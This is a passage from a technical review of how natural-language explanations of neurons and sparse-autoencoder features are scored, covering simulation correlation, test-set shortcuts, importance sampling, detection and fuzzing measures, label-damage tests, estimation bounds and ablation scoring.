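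The program puts more marks on negative examples than on positive ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that answers "yes" unless an example has the number of marks a negative example gets had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5. This rule needs a number that the models weren't given, but a rule that used only the marks, without that number, also scored higher than the models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844. On a second model, for which there were few stored results, Chen couldn't tell whether the marks-only rule did better than the language models.

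Chen then rebuilt the examples so that the marks on negative examples followed the same pattern as those on positive ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while that of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the stored judges, changed by only 0.001, so Llama apparently hadn't been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another judge, did seem sensitive to the position of the marks. It accepted positive examples 24 percentage points less often when their central token was unmarked, although those examples might also have been harder to judge.

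If the test data contain a shortcut, the score alone can't show that the scorer read the explanation, although the scorer may not have used the shortcut. Chen accepts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule's score on the same examples and stops beating it when the explanations are shuffled so that each feature gets another feature's explanation.

### A test without the shortcuts

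Chen also built a test that Jev could pass. For each of the 49 features, the test used five 64-token windows from web text in which the feature was active and five random windows. The active windows were cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. Predicting the central token scored 0.003 on these windows.

Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from variation within windows and 0.045 from differences between them, so most of its score came from identifying the right tokens within a window. These results are good evidence that both models use the explanations, and that the simulation score can measure more than how the test was built.

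The windows are still half activating and half random, so 0.331 isn't the correlation on ordinary text. Predicting each window's true mean would score 0.166. Jev beat that on 34 of the 49 features, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper. All 49 features come from a single SAE on a small model.

### A lead that disappears in rank correlation

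On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev appears to be a better simulator than GPT-4. Its average Pearson correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and it scored higher on 256 of the neurons. Chen chose this comparison and worded its possible outcomes before running it. A difference this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

About 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from the between-text term, and 0.010 from the within-text term. Jev's predictions varied more from text to text than GPT-4's did, which helps its correlation when the test combines texts selected for high activation with random ones.

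Jev's lead disappeared in Spearman's rank correlation, where Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 averaged 0.083, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Jev used a four-level scale instead, GPT-4's rank correlation was significantly higher, although Jev's Pearson correlation was still higher than GPT-4's.

The two coefficients can disagree because they give different weight to tokens with weak activations. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few strong activations. In a rank correlation, a change of one place counts the same near the bottom as near the top, and most tokens have weak activations. For a neuron, much of the order among these tokens may be noise that no explanation would mention, so the rank correlation isn't obviously the fairer comparison. Jev is somewhat better at picking out the texts with high activations, but these data don't support the broader claim that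 it predicts the neurons better.

The simulators also differ in ways unrelated to the measure. Jev receives the whole text, while GPT-4 received only the tokens up to the one it was predicting. Removing this advantage on 100 neurons lowered Jev's score by just 0.002. Jev's training data is secret and could include OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023.

### Whether published rankings are wrong

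Scores can be too high and still rank the features correctly, so Chen checked the ranking by comparing Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets with its scores on the new windows. The rank correlation was 0.73. The snippet scores also had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores of the central-token rule, so position and the shape of the activations around the peak may somewhat influence the ranking. But the snippet scores were closer to the new scores than to the rule's, and Chen found no harm to the ranking in the test planned in advance.

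The test might not be able to detect such harm. Chen ran it 200 times on data in which a random half of the features had an artificial position cue, and it never detected a problem. But the cue hardly changed the order of the features, so there may have been no harm to detect. How well the test would detect a real reordering is unknown.

In the few available comparisons of methods, changing the test examples did not reverse the ranking. Explanations by GPT-4o mini scored 0.098 higher than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo on the snippets and 0.062 higher on the new windows, though the second difference could be due to chance. For Llama-3.1-70B, removing the mark-counting shortcut from the fuzzing examples left the gap between two SAEs almost unchanged.

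Chen concludes that we can learn little about an explanation from the level of its score on these datasets, and that the results don't show published rankings to be wrong. That seems right, because inflating every method's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The Pythia results are the exception to worry about, since the inflation there was larger for one kind of feature than for another.

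### Estimating the full-data correlation from fewer inputs

Top-and-random sampling includes too many active texts, and the correlation is then computed as if the sample were typical. Importance sampling also selects too many of the informative inputs, but it corrects for this afterwards. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to explanations of neurons in image classifiers. The goal is to estimate the correlation, over all 50,000 test images, between a neuron's activation and whether people see the explained concept in the image. Having three people label every image for one explanation would cost about $600.

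A small example shows why so few images matter. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 1,000 images, always at the same strength. The concept is present in eight of those ten and in two others, so the correlation is 0.80. Correlation is an average over images, in which each image contributes the product of its standardized activation and its standardized label:

| Kind of image | Number of images | Contribution of each | Total |
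|---|---|---|---|
| Active, concept present | 8 | 99 | 792 |
| Active, concept absent | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Inactive, concept present | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Inactive, concept absent | 988 | 0.01 | 10 |

Dividing the total of 798 by the 1,000 images gives a correlation of 0.798. Eight images account for almost all of that total, and a random sample of 100 images has a 43% chance of missing all eight.

The estimate varies least if the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of its contribution. Researchers can't calculate the contributions beforehand, because they depend on the labels that people have yet to provide. The method therefore uses a guess:

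1. Compute the neuron's activation on every image, which is cheap.
2. Have SigLIP, the image-and-text model, estimate how likely the concept is to be present in each image.
3. Make the chance of drawing an image proportional to the product of the standardized activation and the standardized SigLIP estimate, ignoring the sign.
4. Mix these chances with uniform ones, in a ratio of 80 to 20, so that every image has some chance of selection.
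5. Draw the images and have people label them.
6. Weight each image by its chance under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance, and calculate the means, standard deviations and correlation with these weights.

So an image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a fiftieth as much. The uniform part caps the weights at 5, so no single unlikely image can dominate the result. If SigLIP's guesses are poor, the estimate becomes less precise, but the weights still correct for the selection. A small sample can leave some bias in the correlation, because the means and standard deviations come from that same sample. *Beyond Top Activations* calls the estimate unbiased, which is strictly true only for a weighted average with known means and standard deviations.

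The researchers measure accuracy by the relative correlation error, which is the average distance between the estimated and true correlation as a percentage of the true one. If the true correlation is 0.50, an error of 20% means the estimate is off by 0.10 on average. They tested 2,048 neurons in a simulation with known labels, using 180 images per neuron. The results depend on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept, which they measure as the probability that it gives a higher score to an image with the concept than to one without it.

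| SigLIP's recognition of the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

The average error across all neurons falls from about 55% to 18%. Almost all of the improvement is on concepts that SigLIP recognizes well, but the method does no worse than uniform sampling on the others. Overall, it needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported a reduction of about 30 times, so the factor depends on the details of the test.

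### Errors in the labels

Selecting the right images doesn't help much if people label them badly. Paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a single rater with that error rate would produce about 300 false positives for every true positive.

*Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule to combine several ratings into a probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, three "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to only 66%, and two out of three raise it to 15%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. The Bayesian method needed about a third as many ratings for the same accuracy, and together with a second technique it cut the cost by a factor of about 40. Evaluating 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations cost $2,160.

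In a check with real raters, the remaining error at this budget was about 25%, or 20% if SigLIP also supplied the prior. This is too large for comparing two similar explanations of one neuron, but averaging over the 100 neurons tested in each model reduces the error. A SigLIP prior also makes the result depend partly on SigLIP's outputs, which complicates the comparison when one of the methods used SigLIP to write its explanations.

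Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations scored highest, but their average correlation was only about 0.2. Two newer methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their reliance on the most activating images, which made their explanations too specific. It attributes the success of linear explanations to their being the only ones fitted to the whole range of activations. Two of the study's researchers had developed that method, but the reason is plausible, since a test on the full range should favor a method designed for it.

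### Correcting a sample of texts

The same correction could work for language models. Calculating a feature's activations over a large corpus takes fairly little compute, and the simulator's predictions are the bottleneck, as human labels are for images. Suppose a collection has 50,000 fragments, and a test set has five drawn from the 20 most activating and five drawn from the remaining 49,980. To estimate the correlation over the whole collection, an evaluator would count each of the first five fragments four times and each of the other five about 10,000 times.

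With those weights, the correlation would depend almost entirely on the five fragments from outside the top 20, which are unlikely to include any of the feature's moderate activations. The usual ten fragments therefore reveal little about ordinary text. Weighting can't make up for texts that are missing from the sample, so an evaluator would need to draw more fragments, with a higher probability of choosing those in which the feature is more active. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a version of this on images, using probabilities based on the square of the standardized activation, without using SigLIP. It was less accurate than sampling guided by SigLIP, but much more accurate than uniform sampling.

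## Detection and ranking measures, and tests on known concepts

Many evaluations don't measure how strongly a feature is active, only whether an explanation picks out the inputs that activate it or puts inputs in the right order. Some researchers prefer such measures because they think correlation rewards explanations that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures and found that correlation does reward such explanations on top-and-random samples, but that correlation on the full data does better than any of the other measures.

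### Hits, misses and false alarms

For a yes-or-no comparison, an evaluator picks a cutoff for the real activations, such as the top 5%, and counts everything above it as active. An active input that fits the explanation is a hit, and one that doesn't is a miss. An inactive input that fits is a false alarm. Four common measures use these counts:

- Precision is the share of fitting inputs that are active: hits / (hits + false alarms).
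- Recall is the share of active inputs that fit: hits / (hits + misses).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).
- Intersection over union (IoU) is hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank explanations in the same order.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a "pets" neuron and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. They give recall, precision and IoU for four explanations, and the table adds F1 and Pearson's r.

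| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", although "animal" is too broad. Precision is perfect for "cat", which is too narrow and misses two of the three active images. "Pet" alone has the highest F1 and IoU. It also has the highest Pearson's r, although r is undefined for "animal" because that explanation fits every image.

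Researchers often test an explanation by showing people a feature's most activating images and asking whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this test measures only recall, so an overly broad explanation such as "animal" would pass.

### Measures of order

Counting hits also requires a cutoff for the simulator's graded predictions, and the choice of cutoff can change the score a great deal. Simulator A from the ten-token example predicts 1 on every silent token, so its F1 is 0.33 if every prediction above 0 counts as active. With a cutoff of 2, its F1 is 1.

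Three measures don't need a cutoff for the predictions:

- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random active token has a higher prediction than a random inactive one. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5.
- AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The evaluator lowers the cutoff step by step and averages the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall.
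- Spearman correlation is Pearson's r between the ranks of the real activations and the ranks of the predictions.

AUC and AUPRC still require a cutoff for the real activations. In the table, any activation above 0 counts as active.

| Simulator | F1 at the best cutoff | AUC | AUPRC | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice the real value plus 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (active tokens in the wrong order) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
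| C (one false alarm, no gradation) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

A gets a perfect score on every measure, so switching from correlation to one of these doesn't help an evaluator who cares about bias or scale error. F1, AUC and AUPRC also don't detect B's mistake, because they ignore all differences in strength among active tokens. Spearman correlation keeps the order of those tokens but not the sizes of the gaps between them. However, a curved simulator scale can lower Pearson's r, while it doesn't change AUC, AUPRC or Spearman correlation.

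AUC and AUPRC can differ widely for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 10 tokens and silent on 10,000, and a simulator gives 90 of the silent tokens higher predictions than any active one. The AUC is 0.99, because the active tokens still rank above about 99% of the silent ones. The AUPRC is 0.06, because the 90 highest predictions are all for silent tokens.

### Detection and fuzzing

In 2024 the research group EleutherAI proposed two alternatives to simulation that require less compute. Both treat an explanation as a classifier of whether text activates a feature.

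In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a few whole texts, then judges which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI drew five activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, added 20 random texts that didn't activate it, and showed the model five texts at a time.

In fuzzing, the model judges marked tokens instead of whole texts. For each tenth of the range, EleutherAI took seven activating texts and marked the active tokens in five and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The score for both tests is balanced accuracy.

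Detection and fuzzing miss different errors. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, note that an explanation can score well on detection if it describes the right kind of text but the wrong token. It can score well on fuzzing if it names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need. They recommend using both tests.

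They also defend discarding activation strength. They argue that SAE features are so sparse that a predictor could capture most of the variance by giving the feature's average active value when it predicts activity and zero otherwise. The earlier formula for on-or-off predictions shows that, for a very sparse feature, such a predictor explains 1/(1 + κ²) of the variance, where κ is the standard deviation of the active values divided by their mean. This is more than half only if κ is below 1, so the argument fails for features with a few extremely strong activations.

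The more practical reason for using these tests is that they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for single-pass simulation. Providers of the best closed models don't offer the token probabilities that the single-pass method needs. Simulating one token at a time doesn't need these probabilities, but it costs $18,700 with the same Llama model.

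Detection and fuzzing scores take less compute than simulation scores and agree moderately well with them. EleutherAI reported a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of the other two. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations matched individual texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is some evidence for fuzzing, but the highest rating meant that an explanation "describes the activation of the tokens" in the text. Such ratings mostly measure recall, so they can't show which score best catches an explanation that is too broad.

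Benchmarks now use detection too. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, reports the share of a model's detection verdicts that are correct, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025). Fuzzing is harder to set up fairly. Besides the mark-counting shortcut in Neuronpedia's stored results, Chen found that EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in a negative example. A rule based only on that position had a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

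### The charge that simulation favors broad explanations

EleutherAI mainly objects that simulation scoring is biased toward recall. Their example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but they argue that a simulator that marked every "stop" could still reach a high correlation.

We can check this with a little algebra. If a feature and its explanation are both rare and each is either on or off, then to a close approximation

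r ≈ √(precision × recall)

The broad explanation has a recall of 1. If half of all uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't", its precision is 0.5 and its correlation over a large corpus is 0.71. If only one in ten does, the correlation is 0.32. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has a precision of 1, and if it covers half of the active tokens, its correlation is also 0.71. Correlation on the full data therefore doesn't favor broad explanations over narrow ones.

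In a top-and-random sample, by contrast, five random texts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens. If "stop" makes up one token in 5,000, there is a 94% chance that none of them is "stop". In the top-activating texts, most uses of "stop" will be ones that activate the feature. A simulator would then make the same predictions from the broad explanation as from the correct one, so both would get the same score.

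The objection therefore holds for simulation as researchers usually practice it, but the sample causes the problem. Detection has the same problem because 20 random texts will seldom include a misleading "stop", and so does fuzzing, because the wrongly marked tokens are mostly other words. EleutherAI acknowledged that their own methods were also biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. They suggested drawing counterexamples from texts that activate similar features, which would be more likely to include near misses, but put their early results with this method in an appendix.

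### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the worry about breadth into two tests that any measure can take. They start with a correct explanation, in the form of a label for each input that shows whether the concept is present, and then damage the labels:

1. In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
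2. In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

A sound measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues count how often the score falls by more than 0.001, after rescaling all measures to run from 0 to 1. A measure passes if this happens more than 90% of the time in both tests, for real and simulated units.

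The clearest example of why some measures fail is a simulated feature that is active on one input in 1,000 and matches its concept exactly. It starts with a score of 1 on every measure.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy and AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
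| IoU and AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearson's r | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because at least 998 of the 1,000 inputs are still correct negatives. Balanced accuracy drops when labels are missing but hardly changes when extra ones are added, since one false alarm among 999 inactive inputs barely affects the accuracy on negatives. Both measures would drop clearly for a feature active on half of the inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that most failures come from poor handling of rare concepts, which is a serious problem for SAEs because their training makes features activate rarely.

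Five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. The real units came from eight settings, including hidden and output neurons of image classifiers and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models. The 90% rule applies to the average over these settings, and only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity exceeded 90% in every setting. In the missing-labels test on the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 and IoU scored 57% and AUPRC scored 84%.

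Correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. The score fell for only 60% of real units. In the simulations, it fell 93% of the time for features active on 10% of inputs, 23% for those active on 1%, and 3% for those active on 0.1%. These figures are close to the chance that 25 random inputs contain at least one of the extra labels. If they contain none, the broad explanation and the correct one give the same labels on the sample. This is the "stop" problem again, and it fits the finding in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that explanations with very high top-and-random correlations could have fairly low F1 scores.

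Errors in real explanations aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories, such as a class of animals instead of one species. They call the results essentially identical, and the same measures do pass, but top-and-random correlation improved from 47% to 70% and balanced accuracy from 0% to 65%. Real categories often add far more than twice the labels, which makes the mistake easier to detect.

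Some measures that fail a test on their own pass when combined. F1 combines recall, which fails one test, with precision, which fails the other. The harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and its reversed version, in which the feature predicts the concept, also passed the simulated tests. An evaluator who already uses detection could therefore keep it and add a measure of precision.

### Units with known concepts

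Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose function they already knew. For example, each output neuron of an image classifier stands for one class. They scored every pairing of such units with a set of concepts and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 classes, they scored a million pairs, of which 1,000 were correct.

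They summarized each measure's success by computing AUPRC over the list of pairs. A measure gets 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one, and about 0 if its scores are random. The table shows the average AUPRC over ten settings, alongside the results of the label tests on real units.

| Measure | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
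| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.798 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.085 |

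Oikarinen and colleagues think correlation and cosine similarity did best because they use the full range of activations, while most of the other measures reduce each activation to active or inactive. The researchers tuned the cutoff between active and inactive for each measure on a small, separate set of neurons, but no single cutoff suits every neuron.

Adding broad concepts greatly lowered the scores of some measures. On the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, nearly every measure scored close to 1 when the labels were correct. Recall and top-and-random correlation both scored 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories and units that represent them. Recall dropped to 0.08 and top-and-random correlation to 0.44, while correlation on the full data dropped only to 0.94. These results are the most direct evidence that correlation on all inputs usually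 distinguishes a class from a broader category that contains it, while correlation on selected inputs often does not.

AUPRC may perform closer to correlation than the averages suggest. It beat correlation by 0.01 to 0.05 in all three settings where the concept labels came from SigLIP, the image-and-text model, instead of from people. These settings are the most like explanation scoring, where a model's uncertain predictions replace human labels. SigLIP's probabilities may also be on a nonlinear scale, which can lower a correlation but doesn't change AUPRC.

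The units whose concepts are known are all output neurons, units that researchers trained to represent a named concept, or detectors fitted to such a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may differ systematically from these units. Many hidden neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they have no single correct explanation.

### Why Spearman correlation does so badly

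A classifier's output neuron gives a tiny but non-zero value to almost every image. Spearman correlation ranks all these values, so most of the score depends on the order of thousands of images that the neuron barely responds to.

Suppose that a correct explanation applies to a share π of the images, exactly those with the highest activations, and that no two activations are equal. The Spearman correlation is then

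√(3π(1 − π))

Each ImageNet class makes up one image in 1,000, so even a perfect explanation of a neuron that detects one class scores only 0.05. A wrong explanation can score far higher. If a neuron for beagles activates slightly more on every animal than on any object, and 40% of the images show animals, "animal" scores 0.85. The differences in activation that produce this score could be as small as a millionth of the neuron's response to a beagle. Pearson's r would then be close to 0.04 for "animal" and close to 1 for "beagle".

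SAE features are exactly zero on most tokens, so those tokens all share one rank. But a simulator that predicts expected values will give them slightly different numbers, which makes the ranks of its predictions mostly noise. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with the same activation on each, a simulator that ranks all of those tokens above the rest gets a Spearman correlation of only 0.17. Rounding the predictions to whole numbers would remove most of this noise.

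Part of Spearman correlation's poor result probably comes from how the study handled ties. Normally, tied values share their average rank, which makes Spearman and Pearson correlation equal when both series have only two distinct values, as in the simulated tests. Spearman should therefore have passed those tests, as Pearson did, and its failure implies that the code put tied values in an arbitrary order. The human labels in the known-concept test are mostly ties at zero, so 0.085 is probably too low. Averaging the ranks of tied values wouldn't solve the "beagle" problem, however.

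### The tests don't cover bias or scale

The label tests change which inputs an explanation applies to, but they don't shift or rescale its predictions. The 18 measures don't include R² or the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). This omission is understandable, because labels of 0 or 1 aren't in the same units as activations, and a researcher would have to calibrate them before using either measure.

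R² and the CCC would both pass the tests in the simulated case, where the feature's values are also 0 and 1. For a feature active on one input in 1,000, the CCC falls from 1 to 0.67 in each test, the same as F1. R² falls to 0.50 when half the labels are missing and to 0 when the number of labels doubles, so it penalizes breadth more heavily than any measure Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. Their results are good reasons to choose correlation over recall, AUC or Spearman correlation, but not over R² or the CCC.

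In their one check involving a shift, Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the units in a model that recognizes the features of birds, then reran the known-concept test. Cosine similarity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 because it started matching the units with concepts that are nearly always present. The other measures' scores didn't change. The researchers count this against cosine similarity, arguing that a hidden neuron's average activation has no functional importance, since the next layer could cancel it by adjusting its own constant terms.

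That argument is fair for neurons whose zero point has no special meaning, but it is weaker for SAE features, because a feature with a value of zero contributes nothing to the reconstructed activation.

### Estimating the measures from limited data

An evaluator always works with a sample of inputs, and the explanation that scores best on the sample may not be the best one overall. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far wrong the choice can go. Suppose there are C candidate explanations and n inputs, drawn independently. For accuracy, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every candidate's estimated score is within

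ε = √(ln(2C/δ) / (2n))

of its true score. The proof applies a standard bound on the error of an average to each candidate, allowing each a failure probability of δ/C, so that the total can't exceed δ. The candidate with the highest estimate can then be at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because its own score may be too high by ε and the best candidate's too low by ε.

Fewer inputs count for other measures. Precision depends only on inputs that fit the explanation, recall only on inputs that activate the feature, and IoU only on inputs that do at least one of these. The proof swaps the names precision and recall because it treats the feature as a predictor of the concept. For AUC, n is multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs with the concept.

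With 50,000 images, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 for accuracy. For the AUC of a concept present in one image in 1,000, it is 0.33, which is nearly useless because AUC usually lies between 0.5 and 1. In simulations, Yan and colleagues also found that accuracy was the easiest measure to estimate and that AUC became much harder to estimate for rare concepts. They suggest considering this when choosing a measure.

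Accuracy is easy to estimate for rare concepts partly because it barely varies between explanations, so ease of estimation alone is a poor guide to choosing a measure. For a feature active on one input in 1,000, deleting half of a correct explanation's labels lowers its accuracy by 0.0005, about a twentieth of the possible estimation error of 0.01. The same deletion lowers IoU by 0.50. This is larger than IoU's possible error, which is 0.33 because only 50 of the 50,000 images count toward it.

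Yan and colleagues give no formula for the error in correlation or AUPRC. In their simulations and on ImageNet, both errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so halving the error takes about four times as many inputs.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that explanation scoring often breaks. Neighboring tokens in a text aren't independent, and top-and-random samples aren't random draws from the model's inputs. The candidates must also be fixed before anyone looks at the data, so a method such as NeuronScope, which rewrites explanations in response to their scores, would need fresh texts for the final score.

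Yan and colleagues tested how much the best explanation depends on the sample by resampling the images 100 times, with replacement, and searching for the best explanation each time. They used Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, two existing methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts. For neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50, the most frequently chosen concept was selected in an average of 79% of runs with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. For a newer classifier, ConvNeXt, the average with Network Dissection was only 28%, and it took an average of seven concepts to cover 90% of the runs.

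They propose reporting such a set of concepts instead of a single winner, and prove a lower limit on the chance that the set includes the right one. The limit depends on how far the right concept's true score exceeds the others', which an evaluator doesn't know. The proof also assumes the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could bias every run in the same way.

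## Putting predicted activations back into the network

Most tests of an explanation only compare the simulator's predictions with the real activations. A more demanding test replaces the real activations in the network with the predictions and checks whether the network still behaves normally. The predicted values then have to match the real ones, because later layers process an inserted 8 as an activation of 8, even if the simulator used a different scale.

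### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues used such a test, called ablation scoring, alongside the correlation score. It takes three runs of the network on the same texts:

1. Run the network normally and record the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
2. Run it again with the simulator's predictions in place of the feature's activations.
3. Run it a third time with the feature held at its mean activation on every token.

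In the formula that Atkinson and Feucht give, the score compares the disturbance in the second run with the disturbance in the third:

ablation score = 1 − D(predictions) / D(mean)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered and the normal next-token probabilities, averaged over tokens and texts. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. An explanation scores 1 if its predictions leave the output unchanged, 0 if they disturb it as much as the mean does, and below 0 if they disturb it more.

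The formula has the same form as R², with changes in the output in place of squared errors. When errors are small, the divergence grows with the square of the error, so the ablation score would about equal R² if the output were equally sensitive to the feature on every token. In a real network the sensitivity varies, and errors affect the ablation score more on tokens where the output is more sensitive to the feature. Neither correlation nor R² reflects this difference.

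### What simulator A does to a network

Simulator A predicts twice the real activation plus 1, so its predictions correlate perfectly with the real activations. Suppose we put these predictions into a network without calibrating them, and the feature's only effect is to make a particular next word more likely. The word has a probability of 12% when the feature is inactive, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to its log-odds.

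| Token | Real activation | Word's probability, normal run | With A's predictions | With the feature at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight silent tokens | 0 | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Ninth token | 4 | 50% | 92% | 18% |
| Tenth token | 6 | 73% | 99% | 18% |

Simulator A's ablation score is 0.06, so inserting its predictions does almost as much damage as erasing all information about where the feature is active. Simulator B, which swaps the two active tokens, scores 0.77, and simulator C, which has a false alarm, scores 0.36. Calibration would raise A's score to 1.

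A's R² was −0.95, which suggests even worse damage. The ablation score is higher because probabilities level off near 100%, so raising the activation from 6 to 13 changes the output less than lowering it from 6 to 1.

### Calibration and the link with correlation

Researchers therefore calibrate the predictions before inserting them. Oikarinen and Weng compared two ways of choosing the slope and intercept for neurons in an image classifier. Tuning the slope and intercept directly for the ablation score gave scores 15% to 49% higher than those from the regression formula that Bills and colleagues used, but the five explanation methods ranked in the same order.

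Calibration removes most of the bias and scale error that the test could otherwise detect. The regression slope is proportional to r, so a useless explanation's predictions shrink toward the feature's mean, and its ablation score ends up near 0 instead of far below 0. The test then mainly measures whether the predictions have the right pattern, which correlation also measures.

It is no surprise, then, that Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. Oikarinen and Weng found a clear quadratic relationship between the two, and a rough derivation shows why. Their version of the score uses the absolute change in the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For small errors, this change is proportional to the error in the activation. After calibration, the errors have a standard deviation √(1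 − r²) times that of the real activations. If the errors and the activations have similarly shaped distributions, then

ablation score ≈ 1 − √(1 − r²)

which is close to r²/2 when r is small. The formula fits the reported averages fairly well, especially for the two methods with the highest scores:

| Explanation method | Average correlation | Ablation score from the formula | Reported ablation score |
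|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Linear explanations, from labels | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.014 |

The lower scores exceed the formula's predictions partly because the formula depends on r², so a few well-explained neurons raise the average ablation score more than they raise the average correlation.

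The two scores would usually rank explanations in a similar order, but they give quite different impressions of how good the explanations are. A correlation of 0.377 looks moderate, while an ablation score of 0.073 means that the explanation prevents only 7% of the disturbance caused by holding the neuron at its mean. Oikarinen and Weng report that most of the GPT-2 XL explanations also scored close to 0 when Bills and colleagues tested them on random texts alone. They write that low scores could come from weak explanations, weak simulators, or neurons that have no simple explanation, and they suspect the last causes much of the problem.

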